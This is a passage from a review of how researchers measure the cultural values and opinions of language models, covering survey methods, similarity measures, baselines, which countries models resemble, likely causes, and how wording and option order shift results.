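People rarely talk to chatbots by choosing lettered options, so some researchers let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards. Rystrøm and colleagues prompted OpenAI's models and Google's Gemma models, in four languages, to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and write down their replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each reply as for, against or neither, and the researchers compared the numbers for and against. Labelling mistakes therefore affect the result. The method may also partly measure the model's predictions of what people think, because imagining a survey is a different task from giving an opinion.

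Rystrøm and colleagues collected 300 responses for each combination of model and language, and discarded those that were in the wrong language or didn't contain the imagined survey. This left between 111 and 299 responses per combination. Where almost two thirds were discarded, the rest may not be typical of how the model responds.

Refusals raise the same problem. OpinionQA removes the refusal option before it compares opinions, because a refusal can't be placed on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", and compares refusal rates separately. People refused 1.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, and 21% for j1-grande, an AI21 Labs model without the same training. GlobalOpinionQA often includes "don't know" or "refused" among the lettered options. Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong, which is reasonable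 when the task is to predict a person's answer but would make no sense for a default profile.

Software that blocks every output except the listed options avoids missing data, but it records an opinion even when the model would have declined to give one. Nguyen and Ahmad left refusals in place, so they could not put two of their twelve models on the cultural map. Llama 3.1 8B would not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in any version of the prompt, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, would not answer the one on national pride. Dropping these questions would have given both models a score, but probably a misleading one, because models tend to refuse on contentious subjects, where countries also differ most. A comparison on the remaining questions could make a model look close to every country.

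### Turning answers into numbers

Questionnaires number their options inconsistently. On many WVS questions about trust, 1 means the most trust and 4 the least. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues therefore replaced each answer *v* with 5 − *v* on these questions, and with 11 − *v* on some ten-point questions. They averaged the recoded values, weighting each by the model's probability of choosing it, and calculated the human average from the same recoded values. Averaging treats all the steps on the scale as equal. Where a survey lists "neither" last, Santurkar and colleagues gave it the midpoint of the other options so that it would not count as the most extreme answer.

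The cultural map requires more steps. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with national surveys, and Nguyen and Ahmad repeated their procedure with a wider range of models. For each of the ten items behind the map, the researcher takes the model's answer *a*ₖ and standardises it with the mean and standard deviation of the national averages:

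*z*ₖ = (*a*ₖ − mean of countries) / (standard deviation of countries).

The item weights found for the countries turn the ten *z* values into PC1 and PC2. The same rescaling as for countries (*x* = 1.81·PC1 + 0.38, *y* = 1.61·PC2 − 0.01) then gives the model's position. Its distance from a country is measured in a straight line. Nguyen and Ahmad averaged the model's positions from ten versions of the prompt.

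National averages vary much less than individuals' answers, and this can push a model to the edge of the map. Suppose that the national averages on a ten-point question about abortion have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A model that answers 10 gets a *z* of 4, far outside the normal range for countries. An answer of 10 is ordinary for a person, but a country could average 10 only if everyone in it chose 10. As with Hofstede's formula, the calculation treats one respondent as a country. Qwen2.5-3B scored *y* = 3.96, so high that Nguyen and Ahmad had to mark it at the top edge of their chart. Some country is always the nearest to such a model, but that is weak evidence that the two are alike.

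### Measuring the distance

Let *p*ᵢ be the share of the model's answers on option *i*, and *q*ᵢ the share of a country's respondents. The difference of means is

|Σ *i*·*p*ᵢ − Σ *i*·*q*ᵢ|.

It is easy to understand but ignores how the answers are spread around the mean.

GlobalOpinionQA uses a measure based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. With *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)/2, the divergence is

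*D* = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ).

Jensen-Shannon similarity is 1 − *D*, which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no option in common. Durmus and colleagues used a variant, 1 − √*D*, and averaged it over the questions. The square root changes the scores but not which country is closer on a given question.

OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving everyone by one option counts as 1. If *P*ₖ and *Q*ₖ are the shares of answers at option *k* or below, and there are *N* options, then

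*W* = |*P*₁ − *Q*₁| + |*P*₂ − *Q*₂| + … + |*P*₍N−1₎ − *Q*₍N−1₎|.

The largest possible distance is *N* − 1, so the OpinionQA score for a question is 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1), which runs from 0 to 1.

The three measures can give different results for which country a model resembles. Suppose a model always answers 3 to a five-point question. Country A's answers are split evenly between 1 and 5, and country B's between 3 and 4. Everyone in country C answers 4, and everyone in country D answers 5.

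| Measure | A: half 1, half 5 | B: half 3, half 4 | C: all 4 | D: all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (lower is closer) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Wasserstein distance (lower is closer) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| OpinionQA score (higher is closer) | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon similarity, 1 − *D* (higher is closer) | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| GlobalOpinionQA version, 1 − √*D* (higher is closer) | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

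The model matches country A perfectly by the difference of means, because 1 and 5 average to 3, although nobody in A answered 3. The model is closer to B by Wasserstein distance. Half of B's respondents already agree with the model and the other half would have to move one step, so the distance is 0.5. Everyone in A would have to move two steps, so the distance is 2. Jensen-Shannon similarity is also higher for B. For B, *m* is 0.75 on option 3 and 0.25 on option 4, so *D* = ½ × 0.415 + ½ × 0.208 = 0.31 and the similarity is 0.69. A has no answers in common with the model, so its similarity is 0.

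Countries C and D show a weakness of Jensen-Shannon similarity, which ignores the order of the options. It scores both countries 0, although C is one step away from the model and D is two. This doesn't matter for a question about which country is the greatest threat, because the options have no order, but ignoring the order on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" discards much of the information.

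A less obvious weakness of the Wasserstein distance is that countries with much internal disagreement tend to look far from any model that always gives the same answer, whatever their people believe. For such a model, the distance is the average number of steps between its answer and each respondent's. A and D are equally far from the model by this measure, though one is divided and the other unanimous.

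Correlation across items uses a whole set of questions at once. If *m*_q is the model's score on question *q* and *c*_q the country's, then

*r* = Σ(*m*_q − *m̄*)(*c*_q − *c̄*) / √[Σ(*m*_q − *m̄*)² · Σ(*c*_q − *c̄*)²],

where *m̄* and *c̄* are the averages over the questions. Rystrøm and colleagues used a version that replaces the scores with their ranks. A high correlation means that the model favours the same things more and the same things less, but the levels can be quite different. Suppose 20%, 50% and 80% of a population support three policies, and the model's figures are 40%, 70% and 100%. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is 20 points too high every time. This makes correlation useful when rating habits differ, and unsuitable for deciding whether a model is more permissive than a country.

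### What to compare a score with

A similarity as high as 0.8 may be easy to get. A model that always answers 3 on five-point questions can't score below 0.5 on the OpinionQA measure with any country, since no answer is more than two steps from 3. A useful baseline is therefore the score of a respondent with no opinions, who spreads their answers evenly over the options.

Researchers have to calculate this baseline separately for each country. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and territories by their similarity to the percentages OLMo-3.1-32B stated when the prompt named no country. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Both the Mongolian answers and the model's were spread almost evenly over the options, so a respondent with no opinions would also have scored well with Mongolia. The effect depends on how the researcher obtains the model's answers.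 On Liu and colleagues' measure of spread, people's answers averaged 0.766, stated percentages between 0.83 and 0.87, and option probabilities between 0.17 and 0.51. Using stated percentages therefore raises the scores of countries whose people are divided, while using option probabilities raises the scores of countries whose people agree.

Even a perfect model should not be expected to score exactly 1, because survey samples vary by chance. Researchers can estimate a realistic maximum with a random split like Wang's, scoring one half of a country's respondents against the other. Ahnert and colleagues did something similar by repeatedly drawing a third of the respondents. For a lower limit, they shuffled the real answers among the respondents, which keeps the overall share of each answer the same but removes any connection between an answer and the person who gave it. Meister and colleagues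 measured the error from using only 30 answers. Even when those answers were drawn from the correct human distribution, the average error was 0.115, about half the error of the best model they tested.

Distances between human groups show whether the gap between a model and a population is large in practice. Santurkar and colleagues found that most of their models were about as far from the American public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Comparing countries can also show that a seemingly high correlation is unremarkable. Rystrøm and colleagues found that most pairs of the countries they studied correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model that correlates at 0.75 with Denmark may match Denmark no better than Brazil does.

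Suppose a model scores 0.80 for similarity with Germany, its highest score among 60 countries. On the same measure, two halves of the German sample score 0.99 with each other, Britain scores 0.95 with Germany, Egypt scores 0.79 with Germany, and evenly spread answers score 0.76 with Germany. Germany is the model's closest match, but the model is about as far from the Germans as the Egyptians are, and only slightly closer to them than a respondent with no opinions would be.

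## Which populations models resemble by default

Most tests of default profiles since 2023 have found that models' answers are generally closest to those of rich, mostly Western countries and farthest from those of poorer countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia. Durmus and colleagues found that a 2023 Anthropic model's answers to GlobalOpinionQA were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) published the full results of the Harvard ChatGPT study, which collected 1,000 answers to each question, in *Which Humans?*. Tao and colleagues then placed five GPT models, released between 2020 and 2024, on the cultural map.

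Two later tests used newer models. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* covers eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Pourdavood (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*

| Test | Model | WVS questions | Countries and territories | Closest | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and colleagues | GPT, 2023 | 262 | 65 | United States, Uruguay | Ethiopia, Pakistan, Kyrgyzstan |
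| Tao and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 10 | 107 | Finland, Andorra, Netherlands | Jordan, Libya, Ghana |
| *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 144 | 66 | United States, Chile | Egypt, Myanmar |
| Pourdavood | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 version | 52 | 89 | Germany, Netherlands, New Zealand | Libya, Pakistan, Myanmar |

The tests agree on the part of the world that models resemble most, but not on the country. In the Harvard study, Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, the four countries MacAndrew names in her account, were in the group just behind the United States and Uruguay. For Claude Sonnet 4, the United States ranked only 14th. Its answers correlated with the American averages at 0.769 (95% confidence interval 0.627 to 0.861) and with the German ones at 0.861 (0.769 to 0.918), but these figures are imprecise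 because there were only 52 questions. McIntyre (2026) reports in *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* that Transformer Lab, a Toronto company, also found leading models closer to Canadian than to American opinion.

### Western or rich?

Atari and colleagues found that GPT's answers tended to be less similar to a nation's the more that nation differed culturally from the United States. They scored each nation's similarity to GPT by correlating GPT's answers with the nation's average answers across all the questions. For the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, this distance and the similarity scores correlated at −0.70. The similarity scores correlated more strongly, at 0.85, with national income per person (on a logarithmic scale) and with the United Nations' Human Development Index.

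Wealth may matter more than being Western. In *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), Qi, Papyshev and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 World Values Survey questions and scored 64 countries and territories separately on each of the five parts of WEIRD. With the other parts held constant, income was the best predictor of the model's distance from a country, and the model was closer to richer countries (standardised coefficient −0.47). Being Western came second (−0.32) and was only just statistically significant. Education, industry and democracy made no significant difference. Rich countries also tend to be educated and democratic, so 64 cases can't separate the effects of the five parts very precisely.

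A country can also match a model well because its people's answers are typical of the world's. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* therefore compares DeepSeek-R1 with the average of all the countries' answers. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were among the countries closest to DeepSeek-R1, but the world average matched all three, and most other countries, better than the model did. The model matched the United States about as well as the world average did, and matched some other developed countries better.

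### Differences between models

Models from the same company can be far apart on the cultural map. The Economist's test of 25 models, published in June 2026, put most of them in the map's self-expression half. Tunguz (2026) notes in *AI Worldviews*, an investor's commentary on the test, that two DeepSeek models, R1 and V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. R1 was almost in the same place as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were also close together, farther towards self-expression than any other model. xAI's Grok was separate from the others, on the traditional side.

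Tao and colleagues had found a similar pattern among OpenAI's models. All five GPT models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied more on the traditional-secular axis, with no trend over time. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, and GPT-4 Turbo was more traditional.

### Are models outside the human range?

Some models are close to a real country on the cultural map. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland, compared with 4.10 from Jordan, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0.24 from Sweden. But the map has only two dimensions, and a model that is close to a country on those may be far from it on others. When Atari and colleagues applied principal component analysis, the method behind the map, to their 262 questions, GPT was among the Western countries on the first two dimensions but an outlier on the third and fourth.

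Pourdavood makes a stronger claim, that Claude Sonnet 4 takes positions "that no human population holds". The test used 55 WVS questions on which countries disagree widely, about subjects such as sexual morality, religion and military rule. Claude was asked each question five times and gave at least two usable answers to 47 of them. On 31 of those, its answers were outside the range of the 90 countries' averages. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, for example, Claude always answered 10 out of 10, and the highest national average was 9.02. On the death penalty it always answered 1, and the lowest average was 1.67.

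Like the cultural map, these comparisons set a single respondent against national averages, which reach the end of a scale only if everyone in the country chooses it. The problem is worst on questions with two options, because any consistent answer is at one end of the scale. Asked whether it would object to drug addicts as neighbours, Claude always answered 2 (no objection). National averages ran from 1.01 to 1.64, so both possible answers were outside the range. The WVS questions about other kinds of neighbours have the same two options, so the count of 31 overstates how unusual Claude is.

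Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may exaggerate the result, and that Claude may have favoured extreme options because the prompt told it to select the one that "best represents your view". Claude's answer on income equality is harder to explain this way. It chose 2 on a ten-point scale, near the end that favours more equal incomes. Many people would also choose 2, but the national averages ranged from 4.37 to 9.37.

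Claude's combination of answers may be more unusual than any single answer. Many Danes reject the death penalty completely, but probably few take the most liberal position on nearly every question. To find out how rare such people are, researchers would have to compare Claude with individual respondents on the same questions. Wightman and colleagues compared models with individuals, but on other questions and only in Europe.

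### Why some country is always nearest

Some country is always nearest to a model's answers, even when those answers are far from every country's. If five countries average 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 on a question and a model answers 10, the country at 8 is nearest. If the scale were longer and the model answered 50, the same country would still be nearest, though 42 points away.

A model can resemble WEIRD countries and still fall outside the human range. Rich Western countries are already near the permissive end on many of these questions, so a model beyond them in the same direction will be closest to one of them. When Pourdavood combined the relevant questions into a self-expression score, Claude scored 1.881, higher than every country, with Denmark just behind at 1.869.

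Correlation ignores such differences in level, so it can rank a country as the closer match even when its answers are further from the model's. Suppose a model answers 10, 10, 1 and 1 to four questions. Country A averages 8, 7, 3 and 2, and country B averages 6, 6, 4 and 4. The model correlates at 0.98 with A and at a perfect 1 with B, although its answers differ from A's by 2 points on average and from B's by 3.5. Claude may therefore hold its positions more strongly than Germans do, despite its correlation of 0.861 with Germany.

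### When people ask for advice

People rarely ask a chatbot to rate homosexuality from 1 to 10, so Pourdavood also rewrote each of the 55 questions as a request for advice. In one, a father says his 19-year-old son has just come out as gay. The father's parents want him to tell his son this is wrong, while his wife wants to support the son fully. Claude Sonnet 4 then read each reply and judged which point on the original survey scale the advice implied. A human coder checked 40 replies and differed from Claude by less than 0.2 points on average, but Pourdavood notes that both may have had a Western outlook.

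Claude usually took a side when giving advice. It discussed several views but leaned towards one in 61% of replies, and gave a clear recommendation in another 30%. On gender and family, it gave a clear recommendation in 80% of replies. It left the matter to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5% of all replies. The judge never scored a reply above 9 on a ten-point scale, so Claude's positions may have been a little milder than in the survey, or the judge may have been avoiding the ends of the scale.

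Telling Claude where the user lived made little difference. Pourdavood repeated every request for each of 12 countries, adding an opening sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". In three quarters of the cases that could be compared with WVS data, the position implied by Claude's answer didn't change. When it did, it moved towards the country's average 60% of the time. The overall shift was not statistically significant for any of the 12 countries. This is a weak test of whether Claude can adapt, because a user who says she is in Egypt hasn't said that she shares the majority's views, and may be asking for advice because she disagrees with them.

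### What produces the default profile

The most obvious explanation is the training text. According to figures Tunguz cites, English makes up 46% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. People in poor countries also write less of the internet than people in rich ones. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) reports that an early GPT-3, before extensive fine-tuning, could already invert or overwrite the values in a text in culturally predictable ways. The old-fashioned answers of Talkie, the model trained only on text from before 1931, also suggest that training text has a strong influence.

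Qi and colleagues tried to measure the influence of training data on GPT-3.5 Instruct. They could not inspect the data, so they used each country's number of internet users, the share of its people online, and its internet freedom as rough proxies. The number of users was unrelated to how well the model matched a country, and the share of people online explained nothing significant. Internet freedom accounted for about a quarter of the link between a country's wealth and the match. The rest may come from other causes, or from features of the text that these proxies miss. The language of the questions is probably not the main cause. IT Brief Australia reported that the results were largely unchanged when Atari's team repeated its analysis with newer models and questions in Spanish.

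The people who rate answers during training may also influence which population a model resembles. Tao and colleagues suggest that raters' cultural bias may have made GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, more secular than GPT-3. But the two models also differ in other ways. Durmus and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by varying the amount of feedback training in the same kind of model. Most of the raters were North American, yet the researchers were surprised to find that more feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. Similarly, Bhatia and colleagues found that small models' values changed mostly when the models learned from example answers, and changed little when they learned from comparisons between answers. Both studies used models much weaker than today's, and neither rules out that the choice of raters can matter.

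Pourdavood instead emphasises Anthropic's written principles. Pourdavood argues that an instruction to choose the least discriminatory response has no natural stopping point, so a model that follows it consistently will end up at the end of the scale. Human raters would instead pull a model towards their own average. When Pourdavood removed the survey instructions, Claude's refusals rose from 15% to 44%, but its answers hardly changed on the 33 questions it answered both times, with a correlation of 0.98. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave almost the same profile.

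These results suggest that the values come from training, but they don't show which part of it, because the two Claude models share a developer, a set of principles and probably much of their training text. Comparisons with other companies' models give little support to the argument that Claude's constitution is responsible. The Gemini and Qwen models are at the far end of The Economist's map, so a model can become extreme without that constitution. The constitution also doesn't guarantee an extreme position. In Nguyen and Ahmad's 2026 replication of the map study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on self-expression than eight of the other nine models that could be placed.

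*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found evidence against the idea that a developer's national culture shapes its model's profile. All eight models it tested, three of them Chinese, matched Germany better than China, and China was among the six countries farthest from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5, an American model, matched China slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 did, at 0.835 against 0.817. The study used stated percentages, which can favour some countries over others, but that wouldn't explain GPT-5's closer match to China.

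Company and state policy may still affect a model's answers on particular subjects. China regulates what AI companies' models may say about politics. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models. The effect was not uniform even on these questions, as GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. A rule about criticism of the government also need not change what a model says about divorce or trust in strangers, so a model could follow the official line on Taiwan and still answer most of the WVS as a Dutch person would.

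On the cultural map, models from different companies and countries nearly all lean towards self-expression, which suggests a shared cause, most plausibly the training text. Their positions on the traditional–secular axis differ even between versions from one company, which suggests that choices made for each version also matter, although some of these differences may only reflect how the questions were worded. Separating the causes properly would require training copies of one model with different texts, raters and principles, changing one at a time. Bhatia and colleagues did part of this with small open models, but outsiders can't do it with the commercial models that most people use.

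## How wording, answer format and tone change the result

In most tests, which answer option comes first has some effect on whether a model resembles Germans or Egyptians, though it should not. Researchers have been trying to measure this effect since 2023.

### The first warnings

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a yearly American census survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Which option was labelled A affected every model's answers, and the smaller models chose A almost regardless of the question. Reversing the options on the question asking the respondent's sex could make GPT-2 seem to represent a population with far too many women. When the team averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options, models without assistant training spread their answers almost evenly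 on every question. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to those of real Americans than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A language model has no sex or income, so giving evenly spread answers to questions about them is hardly a failure. But the team found a related problem with the opinion questions in OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, where models seemed to match whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models without assistant training were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Those groups' answers are the closest to an even spread.

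*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, which asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements and has no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave the test to models instructed the models to pick an option. Without that instruction, two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 gave one valid answer in total.

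Small changes of wording also changed the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement moved its position on the chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

When the team asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model changed in the other direction on any statement. This suggests that the format affected how readily the models agreed in general, not just their positions on particular issues. However, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart through all the rewordings of the multiple-choice test.

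### Option order and answer format

Larger models had the same problem in 2025. Khan and colleagues put 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions, each with four ordered options, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They ran each question three times at temperature zero. In one comparison, they reversed the options, so the list started with "not at all important" instead of "very important". In the other, they required the model to reply with an option's full text instead of its number.

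They rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and measured how far each change moved a model's average answer. They compared these shifts with the standard deviation between 15 countries, which was 0.114. The shifts caused by layout were often larger than that.

On this scale, neighbouring options are a third of a point apart. If a model moves one step in the same direction on a third of the questions, its average shifts by 0.11. Moves in opposite directions cancel out, so the average can shift only slightly even when many answers change.

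The comparison with countries puts the models at a slight disadvantage. A national average can move by a hundredth of a step, but a model's answer at temperature zero can only change by whole steps, even when its probabilities have hardly changed. Checking the probabilities would show how many of the changed answers came from such small shifts. Reversing the options also changed what each number meant, so the test can't distinguish a preference for the second line from a preference for the number 2.

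Many studies use one order, one format and one answer per question. With that design, researchers can't tell whether a difference the size of a typical gap between countries is real or an effect of layout.

### A hiring task

Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that models reveal without being asked about values. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of a set of cover letters for technology jobs in two opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist. This gave 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The researchers then had the five models rate the letters while varying four features of the task.

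| Dimension | Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 4, 5 or 6 answer options | Role given to the model | Reasons requested or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.069† | 0.293† | 0.178 |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168† | 0.088† | 0.064 | 0.487† |
| Long-term or short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067† | 0.367† | 0.770† |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076† | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283† |
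| Power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) | 0.025 | 0.046† | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102† | 0.043 | 0.338† | 0.298 |

Each figure is the size of the effect on the ratings, and † marks the 13 of 24 that are significant at the 1% level. The middle two columns show the standard deviation of three averages, and the outer two show the difference between two averages, so the figures are best compared within a column.

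Requesting reasons had the largest effect. The prompt instructed the model to give its reasons before its rating, but the reply format it specified put the rating first. If the model followed that format, it wrote its reasons too late for them to influence the rating, so the effect would come from the request itself.

The researchers call the differences between the three roles trivial, but the prompts differed in more than the job title. Only the hiring manager, not the career coach or the job applicant, was described as working "for an organization focused on improvement and progress". Someone in that job might well prefer an applicant who thinks long-term, so the effect of 0.367 could be a sensible response to the prompt.

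The results show that a model's apparent values depend on the method used to measure them. They don't show that a model is less consistent than a recruiter, because no people rated the letters for comparison. People might have been inconsistent too, since the researchers chose several of these changes because similar ones affect human judgements.

### From a few dimensions to the rest

Khan and colleagues clustered countries by some of Hofstede's six dimensions, then by all six, and compared the groupings. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index started near 0 and rose above 0.8 as they included more dimensions.

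Some of that rise is automatic, because a grouping based on five dimensions uses most of the same data as one based on six and is bound to agree with it. A stricter test would be to leave one dimension out and predict it from the others.

The dimensions also had different effects on the country groupings in the human and model data. In the human data, groupings based on only some of the dimensions were closer to the full grouping when they included indulgence, and further from it when they included masculinity. In the models' data, including uncertainty avoidance helped most and including long-term orientation did the most harm. However, each model answered for only 13 of the 65 countries, and the researchers pooled the results, so some of the models' "cultural" groups may consist of countries that the same model answered for.

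Since the human data extrapolated about as badly, the test doesn't show that models are unusually incoherent.

### Do steered models miss by more than a citizen would?

Khan and colleagues then told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. They treated a set of answers as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, measured the distance between two lists as

*d*(*a*, *b*) = √Σ(*a*_q − *b*_q)²,

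and calculated

ratio = average distance between models and countries / average distance between countries.

The first prompt told the model to convince readers that a typical person from the country had chosen its answer, and the ratio was 6.14. For the second, software used half of the questions and human answers to search for a better prompt with worked examples, and the ratio fell to 1.94. When the ratio was calculated for each model separately, the lowest values were 5.66 with the first prompt and 1.38 with the second. The researchers conclude that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a country's views than a model told to imitate that country's people.

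That conclusion depends on comparing a summary of many people's answers with a single model's answers. GlobalOpinionQA has no data on individual respondents, so each country's list must combine many people's answers, presumably by averaging them.

Suppose two countries' averages typically differ by 0.15 on a question, and individuals have a standard deviation of 0.3 around their own country's average. A real citizen would then typically be 0.3 from her own country's average, twice the distance between the two countries, so her ratio would be 2. If the countries differed by only 0.08, her ratio would be 3.75.

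A ratio above 1 doesn't show that steering has failed, and a real person might do no better than 1.94. A ratio of 6.14 is harder to explain this way, because individual differences of the same size would produce it only if the countries were just 0.05 apart. The prompt may have contributed, since telling a model to convince readers that it is a typical Nigerian could lead it to exaggerate. Scoring individual respondents in the same way would give a proper benchmark. Even without that benchmark, the fall from 6.14 to 1.94 shows how much a result about steerability can depend on the prompt.

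### When "no preference" is an option

One much-discussed finding about models' values came from questions with no neutral option. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. The model had to reply "A" or "B". From thousands of choices, the researchers estimated a utility for each outcome, which is higher the more consistently the model prefers it. For each country they fitted a curve

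*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives saved. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o appeared to trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. According to Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the same results valued Nigerians at roughly 20 times as much as Americans, with a ranking that ran from Nigerians, Pakistanis and Indians down to Germans, Britons and Americans.

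The logarithm makes these ratios sensitive to small errors. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their *b* values gives an exchange rate of *e*^2.3, or about 10. If *a* is 0.5, the same gap gives about 100.

Khan and colleagues suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking. They asked GPT-4o to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another, for every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders, three times each. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle every time. When they removed that option, it favoured some countries over others.

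This shows that a forced choice can produce a ranking from a model that would otherwise rate the options as equal, but it doesn't refute the exchange rates, because the new experiment always compared one life with one life. In a choice between ten Americans and one Japanese person, someone who values all lives equally would save the ten, so they wouldn't need a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues had also acknowledged that GPT-4o might deny any preference between nationalities if asked outright. Their method allows for indifference in a limited way, because they presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always replies "A" gets a 50–50 result.

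A better reason for doubt is that the original question asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, without saying that the people in the other option would die. A model could treat both options as news and prefer the rescue it considers less likely to happen anyway. This would fit a ranking that runs roughly from poorer countries to richer ones. Neither experiment shows what GPT-4o would do if it had to allocate medicine.

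### Noise and signal on the cultural map

The tests so far show that answers change, but not whether they change too much to support a claim about culture. In August 2026 Nguyen and Ahmad proposed a way to measure this for the ten items used for the cultural map. They tested twelve models, nine of them small open ones, with 30 versions of the system prompt, which consisted of ten descriptions of the respondent, each written in a standard, a friendly and a combative tone. The friendly versions included phrases like "We'd love to hear what you think", and the combative ones included instructions to be direct or decisive.

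For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_models.

The first term, σ_seed, is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten runs of one prompt, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts. The denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

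There were enough answers to calculate it for 117 combinations of model and question. It was above 1 in 49 of them and above 2 in 14. The worst result was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion. The table lists the ten models that had a position on the map, ordered by how far towards self-expression they were in the standard tone.

| Model | Self-expression score | Median ratio | Items with a ratio above 1 |
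|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |

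Size and price don't predict reliability, since GPT-4o was much noisier than its smaller version. A reliable model's position isn't necessarily plausible either. Qwen2.5-3B had no item above 1, yet it was at the top edge of the chart.

The count of 49 depends on how the two kinds of noise are combined. For example, if the seed noise is 0.4, the prompt noise is 1.0 and the spread between models is 1.2, adding the noise gives (0.4 + 1.0)/1.2 = 1.17, which fails the test. But independent sources of noise partly cancel, so statisticians normally take the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives √(0.4² + 1.0²)/1.2 = 0.90, which passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose addition to get an upper limit. Applying the other formula to their published figures leaves about 36 combinations above 1.

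For the OpenAI models, adding σ_seed to σ_prompt also counts some noise twice, because the 30 prompts ran at the default temperature and σ_prompt therefore already included some random variation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sum understates the noise. Its seed noise is zero on every question only because the researchers ran it at settings that removed chance.

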